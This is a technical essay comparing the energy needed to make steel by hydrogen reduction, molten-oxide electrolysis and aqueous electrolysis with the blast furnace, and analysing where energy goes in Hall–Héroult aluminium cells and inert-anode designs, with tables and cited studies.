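| Making the hydrogen that supplies heat or leaves in the bleed | 1.15 | 23% |
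| Arc furnace, electricity | 0.36 | 7% |
| Arc furnace, carbon | 0.31 | 6% |
| Oxygen supply, refining, pumps and other equipment | 0.19 | 4% |
| Total | 5.04 | 100% |

The total is 2.7 times the theoretical minimum. When natural gas supplies part of the heat, it is 4.84. Neither figure includes firing the pellets or rolling the slabs.

The electrolyser accounts for more than half of the energy the plant uses above the minimum. It uses 55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, against a minimum of 32.7, and so wastes 1.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of steel. Much of this leaves as warm water well under 100 °C, which can heat buildings but is of little use in a furnace.

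The easiest improvement is probably to stop burning hydrogen. Making the 21 kilograms that don't react with the ore takes 1.15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of steel, but burning them releases only about 0.70 as usable heat. An electric heater could supply the same heat and save at least 0.45. HYBRIT has tried electric heaters, gas-fired heaters and partial combustion with oxygen. If electrolysers also improved to 45 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, the plant's total would fall to about 4.0, still more than twice the minimum.

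Rosner and colleagues also modelled a similar plant that runs on natural gas. If hydrogen is counted only as the heat it would release when burned, the hydrogen plant is more efficient, at 62 per cent against 54, because the gas plant loses heat converting its natural gas. But the electrolyser also loses energy when it makes the hydrogen. With that loss included, the gas plant is more efficient. It needs 3.85 kilowatt-hours of delivered energy per kilogram of steel, about a quarter less than the all-hydrogen plant.

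### Electrolysis in molten oxide

An electric current can also remove the oxygen directly, without hydrogen. The minimum voltage for hematite at room temperature is 1.29 volts, and each kilogram of iron takes 1,440 ampere-hours.

In molten oxide electrolysis, the ore dissolves in a bath of other molten oxides, such as silica, alumina and lime, at about 1,600 °C. The other oxides hold on to their oxygen more tightly than iron does, so the current separates out the iron first. Liquid iron collects at the bottom, where it acts as the cathode (the negative electrode), and oxygen bubbles off at the anode:

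Fe³⁺ + 3 e⁻ → Fe

2 O²⁻ → O₂ + 4 e⁻

The hot cell needs less voltage for the reaction itself. The approximation used earlier for aluminium gives a minimum of a little over half a volt for hematite at 1,600 °C. As with aluminium, this leaves out the heat the reaction absorbs, which a cell with no other heating has to get from its own current. Hematite also loses some of its oxygen from heat alone at these temperatures, so part of the iron enters the bath as Fe²⁺, which needs two electrons to become metal instead of three.

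A heat balance is a safer guide to the energy needed. The enthalpy requirement is 2.05 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of iron. Heating and melting the iron adds 0.35, the hot oxygen carries away 0.20 unless it preheats the ore, and the slag takes about 0.1. The total is about 2.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, not counting heat lost through the walls.

The extra energy a real cell needs above this depends on its voltage and current efficiency. At an assumed 2.5 volts and 90 per cent current efficiency, the electrolysis formula gives 4.0 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, of which about 1.3 would escape as heat. At 3 volts and the same efficiency, it gives 4.8 kilowatt-hours, and the advantage over hydrogen almost disappears. Small laboratory cells are a poor test of how much energy an industrial cell would need, because they have a large surface area for their volume and usually stand inside a heated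 furnace. They can show a low voltage because the furnace supplies heat that an industrial cell would have to generate itself.

High current efficiency is also difficult to achieve with iron, because Fe²⁺ can lose an electron at the anode, drift back to the cathode as Fe³⁺ and gain an electron there. This carries current without producing any metal. It is also hard to find a suitable anode material, since carbon burns in the oxygen produced there and most metals melt or corrode.

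In return, the process produces carbon-free liquid iron. It needs no coke, pellets or separate melting furnace. The operator then adds carbon and alloying metals to make steel, and casts it.

### Electrolysis in water

Electrolysis also works close to room temperature, in alkaline or acid solution. The product is a solid layer of iron on the cathode.

The alkaline version uses fine hematite particles suspended in concentrated sodium hydroxide at about 110 °C. Siderwin, a European project led by the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, developed this approach. The particles turn into iron when they touch the cathode:

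Fe₂O₃ + 3 H₂O + 6 e⁻ → 2 Fe + 6 OH⁻

The anode turns the hydroxide back into water and oxygen, so the cell consumes only ore and electricity. The minimum voltage at 110 °C is about 1.25 volts.

The American company Electra is pursuing the acid version, which runs at about 60 °C and dissolves the ore first. The plant can then filter out impurities such as silica before plating the iron, which makes the process attractive for poor ores. Dissolved iron from hematite is Fe³⁺, and an efficient plant reduces it in two stages. Turning Fe³⁺ into Fe²⁺ takes at least 0.46 volts and one electron per atom, and plating Fe²⁺ as metal takes 1.67 volts and two electrons. The average over the three electrons is 1.27 volts, so the minimum energy is almost the same as for the alkaline route. A plant that ran both stages at 1.67 volts would waste almost a quarter of its electricity, even with perfect electrodes.

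Both versions have to avoid making hydrogen at the cathode. Splitting water takes 1.23 volts at room temperature, 0.06 less than splitting hematite, so thermodynamics slightly favours hydrogen. The same small difference keeps hydrogen from reducing hematite at room temperature. The process still works because hydrogen forms slowly on an iron surface, though any that does form lowers the current efficiency.

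If each step has a current efficiency of 90 per cent and runs half a volt above its minimum voltage, both routes need roughly 2.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of iron. Half a volt may be optimistic, because HYBRIT's water electrolysers, a far more mature technology, need the equivalent of 0.84 volts above their minimum when everything in the rating is included. Using 0.84 volts instead raises the estimate to 3.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

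The iron then has to be melted. Starting from cold, this takes 0.35 kilowatt-hours per kilogram with no losses, and 0.5 is a reasonable allowance for an arc furnace. The total is then 3.3 to 3.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of liquid steel, not counting the energy for grinding or dissolving the ore.

Direct electrolysis uses less energy than the hydrogen route because it doesn't need to heat large flows of gas to 800 °C or more. A hydrogen plant with efficient electric heating would close much of the gap. Equally efficient cells use nearly the same electricity in both routes, because they need nearly the same minimum voltage and the same number of electrons. Freeing an iron atom directly takes three electrons, and so does making the one and a half molecules of hydrogen needed to free it.

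### Where the projects stand

HYBRIT has the most extensive published results. Its pilot furnace started in August 2020 and had run for 61 weeks of trials by 2024, three-quarters of the time on pure hydrogen. It made more than 5,000 tonnes of sponge iron, in which 98 to 99 per cent of the iron was metal, against 93 to 96 per cent for Midrex plants on natural gas. Leftover oxide affects energy use because it either consumes carbon in the arc furnace or ends up in the slag. In the plant that Rosner and colleagues modelled, about 6 per cent of the iron is lost to the slag. HYBRIT also melted its iron in a 10-tonne arc furnace and produced over 1,000 tonnes of steel.

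HYBRIT says its process is at least as energy-efficient as the industry standard, but its report gives no energy use per tonne. The closest thing to a total is in a HYBRIT text carried by Energy Bulletin, which puts the electricity for SSAB's production at about 15 terawatt-hours a year. That can't be converted to electricity use per kilogram without the tonnage. The next step is an industrial demonstration plant at Gällivare, which the timeline in *HYBRIT pilot scale* (Hyllander, 2025) places in 2028.

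Stegra, another Swedish company, went straight to building an industrial plant, at Boden. It plans to make 2.5 million tonnes of steel a year there in the first phase, using a Midrex furnace designed for hydrogen. In April 2026, Stegra (2026) announced €1.4 billion in additional financing, which it expected to be enough to finish the partly built plant. By the end of September, the company had found that completion would cost much more than it had estimated in June, according to Silva (2026), *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra*. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, put the shortfall at $2 billion or more, according to SteelOrbis' *Stegra needs at least $2 billion in additional financing to complete*, but Stegra declined to confirm the amount. The Swedish government has since hired advisers to consider whether the state should step in, according to Regeringskansliet's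 *Regeringen ska analysera behovet av statligt engagemang i Stegra* (2026). The company blames inflation and the cost of speeding up construction again after a slow period, so the shortfall is little evidence about the furnace or its energy use.

Ore quality may be a more lasting limit. A shaft furnace removes oxygen but leaves silica and alumina in the pellets, and an arc furnace works poorly with the resulting slag. SMM gives the usual requirement as more than 66 per cent iron and less than 3.5 per cent silica and alumina together, which most ore from the Pilbara, Australia's main mining region, doesn't meet. Chevrier objects that the melting step sets the limit and that the shaft itself can take much poorer ore. Consistent with this, several companies are now trying an electric smelting furnace that separates slag from iron before a converter makes the steel.

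The mining company Fortescue produced its first hot metal from such a furnace at its Christmas Creek mine in August 2026. The plant is small, designed for 1,500 tonnes a year, and has a fluidised bed that can reduce fine ore with hydrogen without first making it into pellets. Fortescue hasn't disclosed which ores it used for the first metal or whether it reduced them with hydrogen. It has published no data from running the whole process continuously, so the energy use is unknown, though melting more slag will certainly increase it.

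Boston Metal, the main company working on molten oxide electrolysis, has turned to other metals for now. Banker & Tradesman's *Green Steel Company in Woburn to Lay Off 71 Workers* reports that the company lost a pending financing deal because of a critical equipment failure at its plant in Brazil on 30 January 2026. In May, Boston Metal (2026) announced $75 million in new funding to produce metals such as niobium, tantalum, vanadium and nickel. An investor quoted in the announcement calls these metals the right first market. They sell for far more per kilogram than steel, so a cell that makes them can be profitable at an energy use that would make steel unprofitable. TIME's *Tadeu Carneiro Is Trying to Make Steel Sustainable* (2026) reports that the chief executive still considers the process the best option for steel. But the May announcement gives no cell voltage, current efficiency or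 energy per tonne for iron, and success with niobium would not show that the process can make steel with 4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

### Electricity instead of coal

A fair comparison with the blast furnace must cover the same steps. Today's average of 6.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram includes rolling. Subtracting about 0.6 for hot rolling leaves 5.5, which still includes some cold rolling and coating. The hydrogen plant's 4.8 to 5.0 excludes ore preparation. Judging by the figures for sintering, ore preparation might add 0.4 to 0.7, or less for magnetite, which releases heat as it oxidises during firing.

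| Route to steel, before hot rolling | Delivered energy, kWh/kg | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace, today's average | 5.5 | Company reports, adjusted |
| Natural gas shaft furnace and arc furnace | 4.3–4.5 | Plant model, plus pellets |
| Hydrogen shaft furnace and arc furnace | 5.3–5.7 | Plant model and electrolyser rating, plus pellets |
| Molten oxide electrolysis | 4.0–4.8 | Calculated for 2.5 to 3 volts |
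| Electrolysis in water, then melting | 3.3–3.8 | Calculated, without ore preparation |

With today's electrolysers, making steel with hydrogen takes about as much delivered energy as making it in a blast furnace. The blast furnace figure is for steel made with 10 per cent scrap, which lowers the energy needed, so hydrogen may use slightly less energy for steel made entirely from ore, but the uncertainties are larger than the difference. Hydrogen mainly replaces coal with electricity. Direct electrolysis could save perhaps 15 to 40 per cent of the energy, but only if industrial cells reach voltages that no published plant data yet confirm.

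An industry that burns coal to make its electricity would use much more coal if it switched to hydrogen, because each unit of electricity takes about three units of energy from coal. An industry that runs only on solar power has no coal to put in a blast furnace, so the 5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram all have to come from its panels. A solar-powered industry that also mines coal might grow faster by keeping its blast furnaces, since every tonne of coal would reduce the number of panels it needs, so its reason for switching to hydrogen would be to cut emissions.

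The processes also differ in how they cope with solar power stopping at night. A shaft furnace should run day and night, but its electrolysers can stop if the plant has stored enough hydrogen. HYBRIT built a steel-lined cavern of 100 cubic metres to store hydrogen, and Vattenfall's *HYBRIT* reports that the completed pilot showed industrial-scale storage to be technically possible. The cavern holds roughly 1.8 tonnes of hydrogen at its full pressure of 25 megapascals, enough for about 25 tonnes of steel. A plant making a million tonnes a year would need around 130 tonnes of hydrogen to get through 16 hours without sun, about 70 times what the cavern holds.

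Even with storage, a plant that runs its electrolysers only when the sun shines needs about four times the electrolyser capacity to make the same amount of iron as one running around the clock, if its panels yield a quarter of their peak output on average. Cells with water-based solutions can also stop at night, but they need the same extra capacity. A molten oxide cell would freeze if it stopped, so it needs batteries or another source of power at night.

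Equipment size also affects how fast the industry could grow. One Midrex plant has produced 2.43 million tonnes of briquettes in a year. An iron-plating cell running continuously at 1,000 amperes per square metre makes about 15 kilograms of iron a day on each square metre of cathode. Making a million tonnes a year would take 180,000 square metres of cathode, or over 700,000 if the cells ran only on direct sunlight. A higher current density would reduce the cathode area needed, but it would also raise the voltage and therefore the energy used per kilogram.

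## Aluminium from the Hall–Héroult cell

Electrolysis is still experimental for iron, but smelters already use it to make all commercial aluminium. They can't dissolve the ore in water, as the iron-plating cells do. Splitting water takes only 1.23 volts, while splitting alumina takes 2.73 volts, so the current would produce hydrogen instead of metal. Smelters instead dissolve the alumina in a molten salt, a method that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered independently in 1886.

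The first commercial cells needed more than 40 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a typical cell used 18.5 to 19 in 1948 and 12.9 to 13.5 in 1999. Cells still lose about half of their electricity as heat, but progress has been slow since 1999, partly because this heat loss keeps the molten salt from destroying the cell walls.

### Inside the cell

Alumina melts only above 2,000 °C, but it dissolves at about 960 °C in molten cryolite, a fluoride of sodium and aluminium. The cell is a shallow steel box with a carbon lining, about 4 metres wide and up to 20 metres long. A layer of molten cryolite, known as the bath, floats on a pool of liquid aluminium. Blocks of baked carbon hang into the bath from above and serve as anodes. The current flows down from them through 4 to 5 centimetres of bath into the metal, which is the cathode. Aluminium forms at the surface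 of the pool, while oxygen arrives at the anodes and burns them:

2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

The anodes last about four weeks. Automatic feeders break the crust on top of the bath every minute or so and drop in a little alumina. The bath normally contains about 3 per cent dissolved alumina. Above 4 per cent, some of the alumina can sink and form a sludge that insulates the bottom of the cell. Below 1 per cent, the cell stops making metal and releases fluorine compounds, including potent greenhouse gases.

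No commercially available material both insulates well and resists molten cryolite for long, so smelters keep the cell's side walls cool enough for the bath to freeze onto them. This frozen layer, called the ledge, protects the walls.

### What the carbon contributes

Engineers often put the minimum electricity for this cell at about 6.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium. This is below the floor of 8.14 because the burning anode supplies 3.05 kilowatt-hours of that energy, so only 5.09 has to be electrical work.

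The usual minimum is higher than 5.09 kilowatt-hours because it includes another 0.88 of heat for the reaction and the molten metal. Heating the carbon dioxide to the temperature of the cell takes a further 0.36, based on its standard heat capacity. The total is 6.33, close to the 6.34 in *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance*, a paper on heat loss from smelters. The U.S. Department of Energy's figure that includes the hot gas is 6.16, because it allows about half as much heat for the carbon dioxide.

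The reaction requires a third of a kilogram of carbon per kilogram of aluminium, but real cells use more. Zore's *Decarbonisation Options for the Aluminium Industry* (2024), a study for the European Commission, gives 0.435 kilograms for European smelters, equivalent to about 4.0 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy. Some of the excess burns in air and some crumbles into dust.

The carbon that does react is also an inefficient substitute for electricity. Its free energy is equivalent to 1.03 volts, but about half of this goes into overpotential at the anode. Because the cell needs heat anyway, the heat from the overpotential can be counted as useful, in which case Zore puts the efficiency of the anode reaction at about 80 per cent rather than 50. That is reasonable for a heat balance, but the heat would count for less in an exergy balance.

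### Where four volts go

A cell running at 4.1 volts with a current efficiency of 95 per cent uses 4.1 × 2.98 ÷ 0.95, or 12.9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Each additional tenth of a volt adds 0.31 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

The split below is an estimate for such a cell. The U.S. Department of Energy's older example, a 4.6-volt cell, loses 1.75 volts across the 4.5-centimetre gap between anode and metal, or 0.39 volts per centimetre. At that rate, a 3.6-centimetre gap loses 1.4 volts. The overpotential is half of Zore's 1.03 volts, and the conductors account for the remainder.

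| Part of the cell voltage | Volts | kWh/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible voltage at 960 °C, with a carbon anode | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Overpotentials, mostly at the anode | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Resistance of the bath, for a 3.6 cm gap | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Anodes, cathode blocks, bars and connectors | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Total | 4.1 | 12.9 |

The largest loss comes from the bath's electrical resistance. Carbon dioxide bubbles increase this resistance by collecting under the flat anodes and forcing the current through the gaps between the bubbles. They also add to the overpotential by covering part of the anode surface, as does a shortage of dissolved oxide next to the anode. Some smelters cut slots in the anodes to let the gas escape.

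Among the conductors, the carbon blocks under the metal account for about a tenth of the cell's voltage. Blocks with more graphite would conduct better but wear out sooner, and replacing them means dismantling the cell. Thicker metal bars would also save energy but would use more metal in each cell.

Current efficiency is 95 per cent rather than 100 per cent, mainly because some aluminium dissolves in the bath and reacts with carbon dioxide to form alumina again.

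Only 1.2 of the cell's 4.1 volts drive the reaction, and the other 2.9 turn into heat. Some of that heat is useful, because even a perfectly insulated cell would need 2.1 volts to run the reaction and heat its products (the minimum of 6.34 kilowatt-hours per kilogram divided by the charge per kilogram). The remaining 2.0 volts, about half of the total, produce heat that escapes through the walls, the top and the conductors.

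### What smelters use today

The International Aluminium Institute, the producers' association, publishes two measures of smelting energy in *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity*. The DC value covers only the direct current that flows through the cells. The AC value covers the alternating current that the smelter takes in, including losses in the rectifiers, which turn alternating into direct current, and the power for pollution control and other equipment. Neither includes casting or anode making.

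Zore uses the institute's data to give two world averages, 13.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for 2022 and 14.1. The lower figure is probably DC and the higher one AC, because rectifiers, fans and pumps could plausibly account for the difference of 6 to 7 per cent. If so, Zore's figure of 15.5 for Europe is also AC.

Fastmarkets' *LME WEEK 2016* (2016) gives the institute's 2015 averages as 13.4 for the world and 12.9 for China, the only region below 13. If those are also DC values, the world average fell by only about 1.5 per cent in seven years. China largely determines that average, since it made 59 per cent of the world's aluminium in 2024 (Hasanbeigi and Springer, *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025*, 2025). The institute relies partly on estimates for both China and the world, so a change this small may not be real.

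The best smelters use only slightly less energy than the average. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* cites 12.6 to 12.7 kilowatt-hours DC per kilogram of aluminium for the newest cells at the Alouette smelter in Canada, in results published in 2012, and 12.8 for several Chinese smelters. Newer cells may well do better, but bringing the world average down to Alouette's level would save only about 4 per cent.

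The anode carbon adds 4.0 kilowatt-hours to the average AC electricity use of 14.1, bringing delivered energy to 18.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium, or 2.2 times the minimum.

### From bauxite to metal

The International Aluminium Institute (2022) counts five steps in making aluminium: mining bauxite, refining it to alumina, making anodes, electrolysis and casting. Electrolysis uses the most energy, followed by refining.

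Nearly all alumina refineries use the Bayer process. Crushed bauxite dissolves under pressure in hot caustic soda, leaving iron oxides and other impurities behind as red mud. The liquid then cools, and hydrated alumina crystallises out. A kiln at 980 to 1,300 °C drives off the water. The crystallisation reverses the chemistry of the dissolving step, so in principle the two steps together need no energy and only the kiln does. The U.S. Department of Energy puts the kiln's minimum at 0.13 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium.

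Refineries used about 10.2 gigajoules per tonne of alumina in 2022, according to Zore. Each kilogram of aluminium takes 1.92 kilograms of alumina, so refining adds 5.4 kilowatt-hours, more than 40 times the minimum for refining. The excess over that minimum is nearly as large as the heat loss from the cell.

The energy needed to refine alumina depends considerably on the ore. Gibbsite dissolves above 100 °C, while two other common minerals in bauxite, boehmite and diaspore, need more than 200 °C and more time. In 1985, estimates for refineries ranged from 2 to 9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of alumina. The 2022 world average works out at 2.8, a quarter less than the American average of 3.76 in 1995. Refining seems to have improved faster than smelting, although the two averages cover different plants and ores.

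| Step | Delivered energy, kWh per kg of aluminium |
|---|---|
| Bauxite mining | 0.15 |
| Alumina refining | 5.4 |
| Anode making | 0.34 |
| Carbon consumed in the cell | 4.0 |
| Electricity for the smelter, AC | 14.1 |
| Total before casting | 24.0 |

The total is 2.9 times the minimum for starting from gibbsite. It is lower than the 27.8 kilowatt-hours calculated earlier from American data for 2003, mainly because refining takes about 2 kilowatt-hours less. Another 1.1 kilowatt-hours of the difference comes from how each calculation counts carbon. The American figure includes all the energy in the raw coke and pitch, although some of that material leaves as vapour before the anode reaches the cell.

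Making anodes is inefficient, but it accounts for a small share of the energy used to produce aluminium. The U.S. Department of Energy estimates that only 30 per cent of the energy supplied to a baking furnace goes into making the anodes.

### Why the cell has to lose heat

To stay liquid, the bath has to be a few degrees above its freezing point, a margin called superheat. The surface of the ledge is at the freezing point, so heat constantly flows into it from the bath. The rate depends on the superheat and on how fast the bath moves. The ledge lasts only if the wall behind it removes heat at the same rate.

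Adding insulation outside the wall does not reduce the heat arriving from the bath. The ledge thins until it and the insulation together let the same amount of heat through. If the insulation alone lets through less than that, the whole ledge melts and the bath attacks the wall. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* reports that a wall can then fail within one working day. To prevent this, the walls have to remove 9 to 14 kilowatts per square metre, and the steel shell runs at 350 to 500 °C.

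The operator could reduce the heat flow by lowering the superheat, but only slightly. Below about 5 °C of superheat, the bath freezes around the feeding holes and onto new anodes, and alumina then dissolves poorly and collects as sludge. The workable range is narrow. In the paper's computer model of a 360,000-ampere cell, one of five operating conditions left the walls with no ledge, and two had too little superheat to run reliably. The other two, with a superheat of 7.6 and 10 °C, were only possibly workable, because the cover on top of the anodes would probably have been too hot to remain stable.

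That cover is a crust of alumina and crushed bath, which keeps air away from the hot carbon. A thicker crust should insulate better, but it also gets hotter inside. Parts of it start to melt at 680 to 720 °C, and it can collapse and let out more heat than before. About half of the heat the cell loses leaves through the top, 30 to 40 per cent through the side walls and most of the rest through the bottom.

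This heat is difficult to recover. Zore reports that carbon dioxide makes up only 1 to 1.5 per cent of a smelter's flue gas, which means the hoods mix each volume of hot gas with roughly 70 to 100 volumes of air. The mixture is far too cool to generate much electricity.

### What could still be saved

Moving the anodes closer to the metal is the most direct way to reduce the voltage. Each centimetre taken off the gap lowers the voltage by 0.39 volts and saves 1.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium. But the gap has to leave room for waves, because the magnetic fields of such large currents keep the metal moving. If a wave touches an anode, the current passes straight through without making any aluminium. The gap must also be wide enough for bubbles to escape and fresh alumina to get in.

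Even with a perfectly calm pool, the cell's need for heat would limit how far the gap could be narrowed. At 390,000 amperes, narrowing it by 1 centimetre removes about 150 kilowatts of heating from a modelled cell that loses only 684 kilowatts, so the bath would cool and start to freeze. Alouette avoided this by raising the current from 380,000 to 395,000 amperes as it narrowed the gap. Its cells lost as much heat as before but made more metal. They used 12.6 to 12.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium, against a long-standing industry benchmark of 13.0. That 2 to 3 per cent difference is the best evidence of how much energy a narrower gap can save in practice.

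Wettable cathodes are meant to remove the waves. Liquid aluminium does not spread over carbon, so the cell needs a deep pool to make good electrical contact. It does spread over titanium diboride, a hard ceramic that conducts electricity. A cathode coated with this ceramic could work with a thin film of metal while the rest drained into a sump, and the gap could then shrink to 2 or 2.5 centimetres. The U.S. Department of Energy calculates that this would cut the energy use of its 4.6-volt cell from 14.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram to between 11.4 and 12.0, a saving of 17 to 21 per cent. The 4.1-volt cell above would save less because its gap is already narrower. Reducing that gap from 3.6 to 2 centimetres would save 15 per cent and bring the cell's energy use to 10.9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

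These savings assume that current efficiency does not fall and that the cell can keep its heat. In practice, wettable materials corrode, and crust and sludge block the drainage channels. Chinese smelters tried a related design, with a raised cathode surface to hold back the metal, but the tools used to clean out the cell during anode changes can destroy the raised surface. In sustained potline tests, ordinary flat cathodes with improved heat retention performed better.

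Better insulation works only if the bath also produces less heat, most simply by reducing the current. The voltage across the bath and the conductors then falls too, because their resistance stays the same. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* calculates the effect of reducing the current in the modelled cell from 390,000 to 290,000 amperes without changing the gap between the electrodes. The current density at the anodes falls from 0.81 to 0.60 amperes per square centimetre, and the cell voltage falls to 3.38 volts. The cell would use about 11 kilowatt-hours of DC electricity per kilogram of aluminium, 17 per cent below the world average.

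The cell's heat loss would then have to fall from 684 kilowatts to 410. The Light Metals Research Centre in Auckland has developed heat exchangers for the shell that control how much heat the side walls lose, and the reduction there appears feasible in the laboratory. Nobody had tested an equal reduction at the top of the cell when the paper appeared. Existing low-current cells in China, run at 0.75 to 0.83 amperes per square centimetre, show a more modest gain. They reached 12.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram with a current efficiency of only 90 to 91 per cent, and might get below 12.5 if that efficiency improved.

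Running a cell more slowly, at 290,000 amperes, also cuts its output by a quarter, so the same production would need a third more cells. An industry trying to double quickly would have to build those extra cells before it saved any energy.

Planning smelters and refineries together might save more energy. The side walls of the slower cell would still give off about 1.6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium, at a shell temperature well above the 180 to 250 °C at which refineries dissolve bauxite. If heat exchangers could collect all of this heat and a refinery next door could use it, the heat would replace up to 30 per cent of the refinery's fuel. This is a rough upper limit, because some heat would escape on the way and the refinery's kiln needs much higher temperatures.

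Cutting the cells' consumption to 11 kilowatt-hours DC would lower the ore-to-metal total from 24.0 to 21.8, a saving of 9 per cent. Using all the side-wall heat in the refinery would bring the total to about 20.2, which is still 2.5 times the minimum.

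## Aluminium without carbon anodes

A carbon anode saves electricity by burning, but it also gives off about 1.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram of aluminium. Engineers have wanted an anode that doesn't burn for almost as long as smelters have existed, and Hall patented one in 1889. They call such an anode inert, although it wears away slowly. With it, the cell splits alumina into metal and oxygen:

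2 Al₂O₃ → 4 Al + 3 O₂

Without carbon anodes, the minimum voltage at the cell's operating temperature rises from 1.2 to 2.2 volts, because electricity has to replace the energy from burning carbon. The extra volt adds about 3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium. Solheim (2019), in *Is aluminium electrolysis using inert anodes a blind alley?*, puts the minimum electricity use of an ideal cell at 9.16 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, compared with 6.24 with carbon anodes. Both figures include the heat needed for the reaction and for heating its products, which the floor of 8.14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram leaves out.

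### Can a cell recover the extra volt?

Solheim, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, expects real cells to use the full extra 3 kilowatt-hours. Solheim (2018) argues in *Inert Anodes* that savings elsewhere in the cell can make up only part of the extra volt. His main reason for expecting the full increase is that a cell with inert anodes has to lose about as much heat as one with carbon anodes, and the electricity has to supply that heat as well as the energy for the reaction.

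Supporters of inert anodes expect working cells to offset the energy penalty. *The Role of Inert Anodes in Aluminum Decarbonization*, by the American environmental group NRDC, cites research suggesting that inert-anode cells will use no more energy in practice than today's cells. Inert anodes have a lower overpotential, and the electrodes can sit closer together if molten aluminium wets the cathode.

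The most useful test of these claims is a computer model in *360 kA Hall-Héroult Cell Retrofit Using Inert Anodes and Stable Cathodes* (Bugnion, von Kaenel and von Kaenel, 2019). In the model, a 360,000-ampere cell is refitted with nickel–iron anodes and titanium diboride cathodes, which stand in the bath 6 degrees from vertical. Both versions of the cell run at 4.15 volts with 95 per cent current efficiency, so they use 13.0 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium.

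| Part of the cell voltage | Carbon anodes, volts | Inert anodes, volts |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible voltage | 1.21 | 2.23 |
| Overpotentials at anode and cathode | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Bubbles | 0.11 | 0 (assumed) |
| Resistance of the bath (the remainder) | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| Anodes, cathodes and connections | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Total | 4.15 | 4.15 |

The largest saving comes from narrowing the gap between the electrodes from 4.2 to 2.2 centimetres. This is possible because an inert anode keeps its shape and the cathode is a solid plate, so the gap doesn't have to allow for waves in molten metal. The bath's resistance falls by less than half, probably because the bath in this design is about 60 °C cooler than usual and conducts less well. The lower overpotential saves almost as much as the narrower gap.

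Lowering the cell's resistance doesn't help if the cell then freezes. Driving the reaction and heating its products takes the equivalent of 2.05 volts with carbon anodes and 2.95 volts with inert ones, and only the voltage above that keeps the cell hot. At 4.15 volts, the cell with carbon anodes and its connections give off 757 kilowatts of heat, but the inert version gives off only 431 kilowatts.

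If a smelter changed only the anodes, the lower anode overpotential would recover 0.38 of the extra 1.03 volts, and the cell could run at about 4.8 volts, or 15.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. But it would then generate about 90 kilowatts less heat than it loses. To stop the bath freezing, the operator would have to widen the gap between the electrodes until the cell ran at 5.06 volts and used 15.9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. That is 2.9 more than the carbon cell uses, almost exactly Solheim's penalty. So Solheim is right about a cell that loses as much heat as before, and his critics would be right only if the new cell lost much less.

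Bugnion and colleagues reduce heat loss mainly by making the cell smaller. Upright electrodes fit the same working area into a cell half as long, which leaves less shell to lose heat. The walls still need a frozen ledge, and each metre of the long sides loses slightly more heat than in the longer cell. More than half of the saving comes from the top, where a cover of 12 centimetres of frozen bath and 25 centimetres of alumina helps cut losses from 228 to 47 kilowatts. Such a thick cover would be hard to keep intact on a carbon-anode cell, because workers have to change the anodes every few weeks.

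The design is plausible, but only a working cell can confirm several of the model's assumptions. Bugnion and colleagues set the bubble voltage to zero because they had no data. If bubbles add as much voltage as they do in the carbon cell, the gap would have to shrink by about another 3 millimetres to compensate. They also assumed a current efficiency of 95 per cent. The nearest experimental precedent is a cell with metal anodes that ran at 25,000 amperes, a fourteenth of the design's current.

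The cooler bath may be a more serious problem. Solheim (2021), in *On the Feasibility of Using Low-Melting Bath to Accommodate Inert Anodes*, found a higher risk of anode failure at low temperatures, partly because it is harder to keep enough alumina in solution. If the alumina runs low, the anode starts to dissolve and contaminates the aluminium, which smelters have no cheap way to purify.

Solheim also objects that the comparison is unfair, because wettable cathodes and better alumina feeders would help carbon cells too. Carbon cells are still improving. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian producer, designed the cells of its Karmøy pilot plant for 11.5 to 12.3 kilowatt-hours DC per kilogram, according to Green Car Congress' *Hydro starts aluminum production at HAL4e pilot plant* (2018). Upright electrodes would be harder to use in carbon cells, because the anode would burn away and widen the gap between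 it and the cathode.

### Counting the carbon

The dispute is only about electricity. Delivered energy also includes the energy in the carbon, and on that measure inert anodes save energy even if Solheim is right. The table counts the direct-current electricity used by the cells, 4.0 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for the carbon and 0.34 for making the anodes. It leaves out the energy for making inert anodes, which should be small if they last for years.

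| Cell | Electricity, kWh/kg | Carbon and anode making, kWh/kg | Total, kWh/kg | Multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon anodes | 13.0 | 4.3 | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| Inert anodes, heat loss unchanged | 15.9 | 0 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| Inert anodes, modelled retrofit | 13.0 | 0 | 13.0 | 1.6 |

Inert anodes would save 8 to 25 per cent, depending on the heat loss. The upper figure may explain Zore's claim that they could make smelting 25 per cent more efficient. The retrofit model predicts a cut of a quarter in electricity and carbon together. Cutting electricity alone by a quarter would lower today's average from 14.1 kilowatt-hours to 10.6, only 1.4 above the ideal cell, and no known design comes close to that.

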